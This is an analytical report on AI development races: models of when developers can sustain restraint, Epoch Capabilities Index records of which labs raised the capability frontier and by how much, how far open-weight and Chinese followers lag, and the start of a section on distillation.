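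In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when risk is in the high range, each firm is willing to hold back even if the other would hold back no matter what. In the middle range, firms can sustain restraint by threatening to race if their rival does. A developer that promises to take small steps whatever its rival does gives up this threat.

Secrecy also weakens restraint. If each firm's models stay hidden for six months and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Longer delays make restraint harder to sustain in the middle range, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track internal progress. Information about whether a rival is keeping its side of a bargain can reduce risk, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information about how strong each team is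 increases it.

Some experimental evidence bears on whether people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Participants' early choices, their opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, beyond participants' general appetite for risk. A leader's restraint might reassure a rival that is behind, but a leader that is overtaken may not stay restrained for long. This is weak evidence about companies, which have boards, investors and far more at stake than participants in an experiment.

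### Assumptions that decide the answer

The predictions depend heavily on what a company gains by being first. If the first to arrive takes everything, a leader that promises to go slowly gives its rivals a reason to speed up. Askell and colleagues point out that coming second can be an advantage, because a late entrant can use the leader's research and learn from its market. They also note that AI development may have no finish line, so a company that loses the lead could win it back later. If either point holds, the leader loses less by holding back, and its rivals gain less by speeding up.

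Most of the models have only two players, but several companies compete at the AI frontier. With one rival, A's restraint can change the whole race, but the three-team example shows how competition between A's rivals can cancel the benefit. The two 2026 models by Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms understand the danger and would suffer from it equally. If B thinks the danger is small, it will act as if it were in the low-risk range and race, whatever A does.

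Neither of those two models includes spillover. Aghion and colleagues do include imitation, but at a rate that doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is. Any slowdown from spillover would be in addition to B's deliberate reaction.

The two 2026 models also assume that capability grows smoothly rather than through separate releases. A follower that catches up therefore only matches the leader at that moment and does not advance the frontier. These models can help predict whether B will race, but not how far a release from B will advance the frontier.

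## Benchmark records: which developers took the largest steps

Public test results since 2023, unlike formal models, can show which companies raise the frontier and by how much, at least for the best publicly available model. OpenAI took the two largest frontier steps, both in late 2024. Other companies have since made jumps just as large over their own previous models, but those jumps moved the frontier much less because a rival had already made most of the same gain.

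### How the index works

No single test works as a yardstick for several years. A test hard enough to separate the models of 2026 would have given every model of 2023 a score near zero, and a test from 2023 gives current models almost full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark. It also estimates a slope *a* for each benchmark, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability:

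expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability score of 150 should get 50% on it, a model at 155 should get 73%, and a model at 160 should get 88%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 130, all three should get between 98% and 100%, which makes them hard to distinguish.

The calculation infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of the same benchmarks, and this overlap links old tests to new ones. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs results on at least four to get a score. Google DeepMind, one of the developers in the ranking, funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers worked on it, but Epoch owns and runs the index.

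The index's scores have no natural unit. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. By that conversion, a two-point step makes the time horizon about a third longer, and a 6.6-point step makes it about two and a half times as long.

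Most recent scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction. Claude Fable 5, for example, has a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

### The record models

The scores below come from Epoch AI and use data from September 1, 2026. Each step is the difference between two of these scores. A developer's own step is its model's score minus the score of its best earlier model in Epoch's full table, which includes models that never held the record.

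| Released | Model | Developer | Score | Frontier step | Own step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | – | – |
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
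| Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
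| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

The two large steps, o1-mini and o1, came from a new training method. Both models were among the first *reasoning models*, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. No later step in the table exceeded 3.2 points, and the median of all 17 steps was about two points.

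They are also the only steps that clearly exceed the measurement error. The interval for o1-mini starts at 133.0, three points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the interval for o1 starts almost three points above the top of o1-mini's. The intervals for every other pair of successive records overlap, so some of those models may not have raised the frontier. Claude Opus 4.6, on the other hand, missed the record in February 2026 by less than a tenth of a point. Overlap is only a rough test, because an error in one benchmark can shift two models' scores together. Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian version of the index, which allows direct comparisons between models, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

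Scores also change when new results come in, even for old models. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 points in May 2026, which is 2.4 points below its September score. That difference is larger than most frontier steps. The dates assigned to models also affect step sizes. An older Epoch AI dataset had a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with 132.3 points. Using that entry would have made o1-mini's frontier step only 4.1 points. The newer table separates the May version from a much stronger one that Google released in September, 12 days after o1-mini.

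Later releases look similar. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. That was two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its frontier step was about four points at most. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index.

### Big jumps that hardly moved the frontier

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.2 points higher than any earlier Google model but raised the frontier by only 2.8 points, because OpenAI had already reached 150.3. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Anthropic's previous best public model, Claude Opus 4.8, and raised the frontier by 0.8 points.

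The most extreme case is Meta, whose best model in April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.0. A year later it released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6. That gain of 19.5 points is about three times as large as any frontier step in the table, yet Muse Spark was six points short of the record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, each gained more than seven points on their predecessors without raising the frontier, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 each gained more than six.

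A developer's large step over its own previous best is a poor guide to how much new capability the public has to adjust to, unless that developer was already in the lead. OpenAI's steps over its own previous best were the same as its steps over the industry's previous best with o1 and again with its three record models in early 2026.

OpenAI's models account for about 29 of the 36 points the frontier has gained since GPT-4, Google's for five, and Anthropic's for two. These figures don't measure how much each company contributed to research, since a developer that matches the record a day late adds nothing to its total. They also depend on which model versions are included. Without OpenAI's Pro models, which use extra computing power on each answer, Fable 5 would have raised the frontier by 3.8 points instead of 0.8, the largest step since o1.

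### Leaving one developer out

A crude way to test how much a company matters is to delete its models from Epoch's table and work out the steps again. The largest frontier steps then change as follows:

| Developer left out | Largest step since January 2024 | Largest step since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | o1-mini, 6.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 3.2 |
| OpenAI | Gemini 3 Pro, 6.1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 6.1 |
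| Google | o1-mini, 6.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 4.8 |
| Anthropic | o1-mini, 7.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 3.2 |

Without OpenAI, the best model before Gemini 3 Pro would have been Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 146.9 points, so Google's release would have raised the frontier by more than twice as much as it did. But over the longer period, removing OpenAI makes the largest step slightly smaller, because OpenAI took the biggest steps as well as releasing models that made other companies' steps smaller. Without Anthropic, o1-mini's step would have been a point larger, because the model it overtook was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the largest step since 2025 would have been the same.

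The results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a developer near the frontier makes its rivals' steps smaller. They don't show what would have happened without that developer, because its rivals would have behaved differently and its staff, customers and chips would have gone elsewhere. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all released reasoning models within six months of o1-mini. If they got the idea from OpenAI, the method would have arrived later without OpenAI, possibly as one large step by the next company to find it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro only 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Without pressure from Google, it might have waited longer and released something stronger.

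### Releasing more often, or less

Removing a whole company is also a much bigger change than having it take smaller steps. To isolate the effect of step size, one can leave every company's progress as it was and change only which models a single company released.

OpenAI's releases in early 2026 show how much a developer's own intermediate models can limit the size of its steps. The company went from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, a gain of 6.6 points, in three steps over about four months. If it had skipped the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models, the best competing model when GPT-5.5 Pro came out would have been Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.9, and GPT-5.5 Pro would have raised the frontier by 5.8 points instead of 3.2. Rivals' models alone would therefore have reduced the 6.6-point jump by less than a point, far less than OpenAI's intermediate releases did.

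Intermediate releases did less to reduce the largest step in 2024. If OpenAI had held back its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, and started with o1 in December, o1 would have raised the frontier by 7.5 points. The largest actual step was 6.6 points. The early release was itself a big jump, so it split the gain into two steps, neither of which was small.

A company that isn't in the lead can also make frontier steps smaller by releasing more often. Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, raising its score from 130.0 to 134.3. If the model had improved steadily since June, an interim version released on September 11, the day before o1-mini, would have scored about 132.9. The frontier step to o1-mini would then have been 3.8 points. Splitting up Anthropic's models any other way would not have reduced the largest step, because none of its record models raised the frontier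 by more than 1.2 points.

OpenAI could have produced the same smoothing by waiting. If it had released o1-mini just after Anthropic's October update, the frontier step would have been 2.4 points, even though the model and OpenAI's own step would have been the same. But like staged release, the delay would have smoothed only the public frontier.

### The acceleration of 2024

The reasoning models produced two large steps and also sped up progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by about 6 points a year before them and has risen by about 14 points a year since. The two trend lines are also 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released o1-mini, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

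A nine-month jump is modest next to AlphaZero's lead of about ten years over earlier Go programs, and it came in a heavily funded industry, where Christiano expected smaller jumps. The method also spread quickly. Since o1, developers have set a new record about every seven weeks, so the steps have averaged only 1.8 points even though progress has been faster.

Epoch AI first dated the acceleration in AI capabilities to April 2024, several months before o1-mini, and estimated it at 90%. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models best described three of the measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, but the result held when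 Epoch spread each gain evenly over the days between records.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, which lets developers train a model on the ones it gets right. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to grade.

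*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration could be an artifact of measurement, because researchers design new benchmarks around what current models can and can't do, so the scale partly depends on the models it measures. It compares the ECI to IQ, where modeling assumptions determine the size of the intervals and going from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain as going from 115 to 130. This is a serious objection to treating every ECI point as an equal amount of capability. It matters less for the order of the models, and the largest steps would still be larger than the rest if the scale were moderately stretched. Comparisons between 2023 and 2026 are less reliable.

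Perfect scores are also a technical problem because the curve in the formula approaches 100% without ever reaching it. A statistician has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one, and the choice of replacement is somewhat arbitrary. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new Bayesian index is sensitive to this choice. The strongest models get the most perfect scores, so this uncertainty mainly affects the frontier models' index scores.

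### Anthropic's internal index

Public scores miss jumps inside companies, but Anthropic has published some evidence of such a jump, using a version of the ECI that it built for its own models. This internal index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Few results connect the public and private tests, so scores on the two indexes aren't comparable. Anthropic also published its scores only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values extracted from the image.

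Anthropic fitted a straight line through eight of its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and found a gain of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced that April but withheld from general release, was 5.8 points above the line. At the usual pace, Anthropic would have needed another five months to reach that score. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public, which was only 1.0 point above the line, within the normal scatter.

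If Opus 4.6 was close to the line, Anthropic's step from it to Mythos Preview was about eight points in two months. People with access to Mythos Preview saw a much larger jump than customers who got Opus 4.7. On Epoch's public index, no record model since o1-mini has been more than about 1.7 points above the trend, or six weeks ahead of it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Epoch fitted its line through the record models, while Anthropic left Mythos Preview out of its fit.

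A single model is weak evidence that the pace has changed. Anthropic estimated that its progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. It attributed the jump to human research, without giving details. Opus 4.7 returned to the earlier trend, which suggests that Anthropic's other models were not yet improving faster, though it came only nine days after Mythos Preview, which was hardly enough time for that model to help improve them.

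### Steps in danger and in social effect

The main ECI could easily fail to reflect a jump in hacking ability, because almost none of its benchmarks cover cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch built a separate Cyber ECI with 34 additional tests for this reason. A specialized model could be dangerous in its own field and still have a low general score.

The frontier also moves at different times in different fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but Lee reports that it scored 164 on the software engineering index, three points below Claude Fable 5.1, which was already available.

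Developers can also train toward the benchmarks, which makes a model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the leaders than their scores indicate. Benchmark comparisons between the best open-weight models and the best publicly available models are therefore less reliable than comparisons among the leading closed models.

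Social effects depend on what people can get done with a model and on its price and availability, none of which the ECI measures directly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch's trial of six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two models at the top of the ECI, so a new record on the index doesn't mean that a model can take over an employee's work.

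## How fast followers, open-weight developers and new entrants catch up

Meta's Muse Spark gained 19.5 points in April 2026 without moving the public frontier, because Google had passed its score 141 days earlier. That delay is a follower's *lag*, the time between the frontier first reaching a score and the follower reaching it. Lag roughly indicates how long a leader can go without improving before someone else takes the next step. If the leader stops improving, a follower that is five months behind and keeps up its pace will catch up in about five months.

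### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first public availability of a proprietary model with an equal or higher score and the day a developer published an open model's weights (its trained parameters). The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached an equal or higher score.

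By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The 64-day lag is a better measure of how fast Moonshot works, while the 93-day lag better shows how far ahead the closed models were in early December.

For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI instead compared the best open-weight model so far with earlier record models. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

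Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the two groups would be level in about 11 months. It would be a mistake to rely on that projection, since a follower can improve quickly while it uses known methods and then slow down when it has to find new ones.

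### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a lenient test. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older record model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The six-month figure fits the 8-point gap better, because the frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, and at that pace it takes about seven months to gain 8.

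Estimates of the lag also vary widely because the frontier moves in steps. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, was 130 days behind by Raschka's count, but only 34 days behind when the same method is applied to ECI scores. R1's ECI score fell between those of o1-mini, which was 130 days old, and o1, which was 34 days old. Because no model set a record between those two, a slightly lower score for R1 can add about three months to its lag. The estimates for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, differ even more. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus and gets a lag of 9.8 months, but V3's ECI score is almost seven points above Claude 3 Opus's and places it 105 days behind the frontier.

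Developers also tune their models to published benchmarks, which is much harder with private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six on the public ones. Index-based estimates of a three- or four-month lag are therefore probably too low.

In cybersecurity, the measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. That was higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On Epoch's Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), according to Mantell and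 Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put it six to seven months behind closed models in October 2026, when the best of them had reached 171.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, one of them GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the corresponding US government center, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

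These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so followers may be further behind the inside frontier than the figures suggest.

### How far China is behind

Many of the closest followers are Chinese, and so are most of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI publishes scores and release dates that can be used to calculate China's lag behind the United States, including Chinese models whose weights were not published. The table lists some of the models that were China's best when they came out.

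| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | Days since a US model passed that score | Points below the best US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 420 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 129.1 | 91 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 133.1 | 105 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 34 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 162 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 146.1 | 204 | 4.2 |
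| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 173 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 159 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 157.3 | 133 | 5.2 |

No Chinese model has set an overall record on the index since GPT-4. From July 2025 to July 2026, ten models in turn became China's best. Their lags ranged from 100 to 236 days, with a median of just over five months.

A shorter lag in months can be a larger gap in points. DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months behind but only three points short, because the frontier had barely moved since GPT-4. K3 was less than five months behind but five points short. At today's pace, a follower has to gain more than twice as many points as in 2023 to make up the same number of months.

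### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025, both with downloadable weights. R1 was a reasoning model built on V3, which answered directly. No open-weight model before R1 had scored higher than V3, so R1 raised the downloadable frontier by 6.6 points in 25 days. That step was as large as the one the public frontier had taken with o1-mini four months before. R1 didn't move the public frontier because it scored about three points below o1.

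DeepSeek's famous cost figure of $5.576 million is for training V3. In its technical report, the company calculated this from 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the price of buying the chips and the further training that produced R1.

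With those exclusions, the $5.6 million figure for V3 is believable. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about a sixth of the computing power used for GPT-4, though it scored seven points higher. The updated R1 of May 2025 was built on V3, and its total, including V3's training, was only about a fifth more than V3's alone. But a company starting from nothing could not have made V3 for $5.6 million, because it would first have had to do the research.

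On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips than expected. The cost figure had been public for a month by then, and R1 for a week.

R1 showed people in January how quickly another developer could reproduce the newest method and give the result away. The surprise can't have been its level of capability, which o1 had already reached, or its training cost alone. *Kimi K3*, from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, describes R1 as the work of a Chinese lab that switched to reasoning models extremely quickly and released one before many American companies did. Epoch AI describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. R1 was therefore a real jump in the capability available to people who couldn't afford o1, or who wanted a model they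 could run and modify themselves.

R1 also shows how little time OpenAI had to release o1 before another developer would have set the record. If OpenAI had held o1 back for five more weeks and nothing else had changed, R1 would have taken the public record from o1-mini with a step of 3.1 points. If OpenAI had released no reasoning models at all, R1 would have raised the frontier by 4.6 points over the previous best, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second case is less plausible, since DeepSeek might not have switched to reasoning models so early without OpenAI's example. Accusations that DeepSeek also copied OpenAI's outputs make its independence harder to judge.

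### Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3 is a more recent case, and a less mysterious one. Interconnects attributes it to good execution in known areas such as data, algorithms and model design, whereas R1 had depended on a quick change of direction. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 2026, through its website and a paid API. The software developer Simon Willison noted at the time that Moonshot had promised to release the weights by July 27. It seems to have met that deadline, since *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists K3 among July's open-weight releases, and Raschka's 95-day lag, counted from GPT-5.5's launch on April 23, ends on July 27.

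Moonshot's K3 scored 6.3 points more than the company's previous best model, Kimi K2.6, but 5.2 points less than Claude Fable 5, so it did not raise the public frontier. The best open-weight model before K3 was GLM-5.2, at 152.0 points. The release of K3's weights therefore raised the open-weight frontier by 5.3 points, the largest rise in that frontier since R1.

It was also larger than any step on the public frontier between January 2025 and September 2026, the largest of which was 3.2 points. People who rely on downloadable models have recently faced bigger jumps than customers who always buy the best model on sale. Only other open-weight releases can smooth those jumps. A closed developer can't do so by releasing more often, because its intermediate models never become downloadable.

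Moonshot's choice of tests made K3 look closer to the leaders than the ECI does. According to scaling01, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but the ECI puts it almost four points lower. Outsiders had a chance to examine the model in the 11 days between its launch and its release for download. The US and UK governments published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, while Moonshot still controlled access.

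### xAI, a newcomer with money

DeepSeek and Moonshot caught up with comparatively few chips. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, tried to catch up by using many. In 2024 it raised two rounds of $6 billion each and built a data center in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months.

In December 2024, xAI's Grok-2 model was six points below the frontier on the ECI. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 146.9, while the record holder, OpenAI's o3-pro, scored 147.5, a difference within the measurement error. xAI, a new company, had caught up with the best public models in about two years.

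No xAI model has set a record in Epoch AI's data, and by July 2026 Grok 4.5 was more than eight points behind the leading model. xAI took large steps, but only to levels of capability that other developers had already reached. Christiano's bet that newcomers would start slightly below the best existing system holds up well in xAI's case.

xAI's spending also bought less capability than one might expect. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. xAI's speed shows that a rich entrant can become a close rival before a leader's two-year pause would end, but it is weaker evidence that such an entrant could suddenly jump far past everyone else.

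### Do followers only repeat old steps?

The usual argument against worrying about followers is that their models stay below the frontier, so society has already encountered something at least as capable. A general review by Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In AISI's hacking tests since 2023, the most capable models have always been closed.

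That is a good argument about the public frontier, but nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well at hacking three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November. AISI treats the months between June and November as advance notice of when such capabilities will be available without safeguards.

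The notice is useful only if defenders act on it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Stronger closed models already existed, but a criminal using one would have had to get past its developer's safeguards, so GLM-5.3 still posed a new threat to defenders.

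A follower can also catch up if the leader slows down. Moonshot's K3 started about five points behind. If Moonshot improved at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, it would draw level in a little over four months if the leaders stopped improving, and in about nine months if they improved at half that pace. Both figures assume that Moonshot would keep up its pace with less to learn from the leaders.

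Whether a follower catches up depends as much on which companies slow down as on how long they do. If Anthropic alone had stopped releasing models at the end of February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro would still have been ahead of K3 in July. If OpenAI alone had stopped, Claude Fable 5 would have been ahead. If both had stopped, K3 would have taken the public record from GPT-5.3 Codex, but by only 1.1 points.

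A large American rival is the more likely company to pass a slowing leader. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public in October 2026 with an ECI score of 166. Mantell and Stewart call this a big jump from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had scored 157 in early September. Argon was still three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch by then scored at 169. If the frontier had been five points lower, about four months' progress, Argon would have raised it by two. A follower's nine-point jump can quite easily raise the frontier, although most of the jump would still repeat what others had done.

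### Shrinking returns to computing power

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will come close to the leaders even if the leaders spend vastly more. By "meek" models they mean those with small computing budgets. Their argument concerns *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss is better. They use this relationship between loss and training compute *C*:

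loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

No amount of computing power removes the 1.7. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the rest by about 30%, so each one brings a smaller improvement than the last.

Suppose a leader and a meek developer both start with a budget of $1,000. Cheaper chips increase the compute they can buy by a factor of 1.4 a year, and better algorithms make it 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer never raises its budget, while the leader multiplies its own by about 3.6 every year. The formula then gives these gaps:

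| Years since the start | Leader's budget relative to the meek developer's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years. After that, the shared improvements help the meek developer more than extra money helps the leader, which has little avoidable loss left. With an older and less favorable scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

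The result depends largely on the meek developer getting every algorithmic improvement as soon as the leader does. If it benefited only from cheaper chips, the same formula would put the gap after ten years at 0.49 instead of 0.09. A leader that hid its methods could therefore keep much more of its advantage, at least until rivals found those methods themselves.

A small difference in loss can also make a large difference on tasks with many steps. If a task requires five correct steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right finishes it 59% of the time, and one that gets 80% right finishes it 33% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps. They also doubt that their analysis applies when developers train AI on its own output or by trial and error, because such systems can learn things that predicting human text would not teach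 them. The reasoning models of 2024 used that kind of training.

Their data are mixed too. The best models at a fixed low price converged quickly with the best models overall, but a comparison of models with the same number of parameters was inconclusive, and the gap there may even have grown. A later example supports them. Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, scored within a point of it with less than 1% of the training compute, by Epoch AI's rough estimate.

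If this argument is right, a rival can't easily produce a huge frontier step just by spending more, which should make the largest jumps smaller. But rivals would also stay close, so a leader that held back would lose its place sooner. The argument also doesn't rule out large steps from new methods, which produced the largest steps on the ECI.

### Chips as a limit on followers

Chinese followers are closer behind than their scarce chips would suggest. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched models that had been out for less than six months, and Moonshot trained it with roughly an eleventh of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

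Following takes less compute than leading, because a follower knows which methods work and can skip many failed experiments. It loses this advantage when it reaches the frontier. A Chinese company that caught up with a paused leader would have to do its own exploration, sharing with domestic competitors a national compute supply about a seventh as large as America's. Its progress would probably be slower than when it was catching up. Google, OpenAI and xAI have no comparable shortage, so China's lack of chips does little to stop one of them from taking the step that a cautious American rival has declined.

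## Experiments on copying a leading model from its outputs

A leader's slowdown would slow its followers more if they rely heavily on distilling its models, which means training their own models on its models' outputs. Since 2023, researchers have tested how much a weaker model can learn this way. In 2026, American companies and security agencies published accounts of Chinese developers doing this on a large scale.

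### How distillation works

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes copying a model in three steps. First, a developer gives the stronger model, or *teacher*, a large set of problems and saves its solutions, including the step-by-step working before each answer (the *reasoning trace*). The developer then throws out the wrong solutions, which in mathematics only requires comparing each result with a known answer. Finally, the developer trains the weaker model, or *student*, to write the remaining solutions.

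A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose the teacher gave "seven" a probability of 70% and "eight" 25%, and wrote "seven". A developer who had all the probabilities could train the student to match them by minimizing

−Σ *p* log *q*

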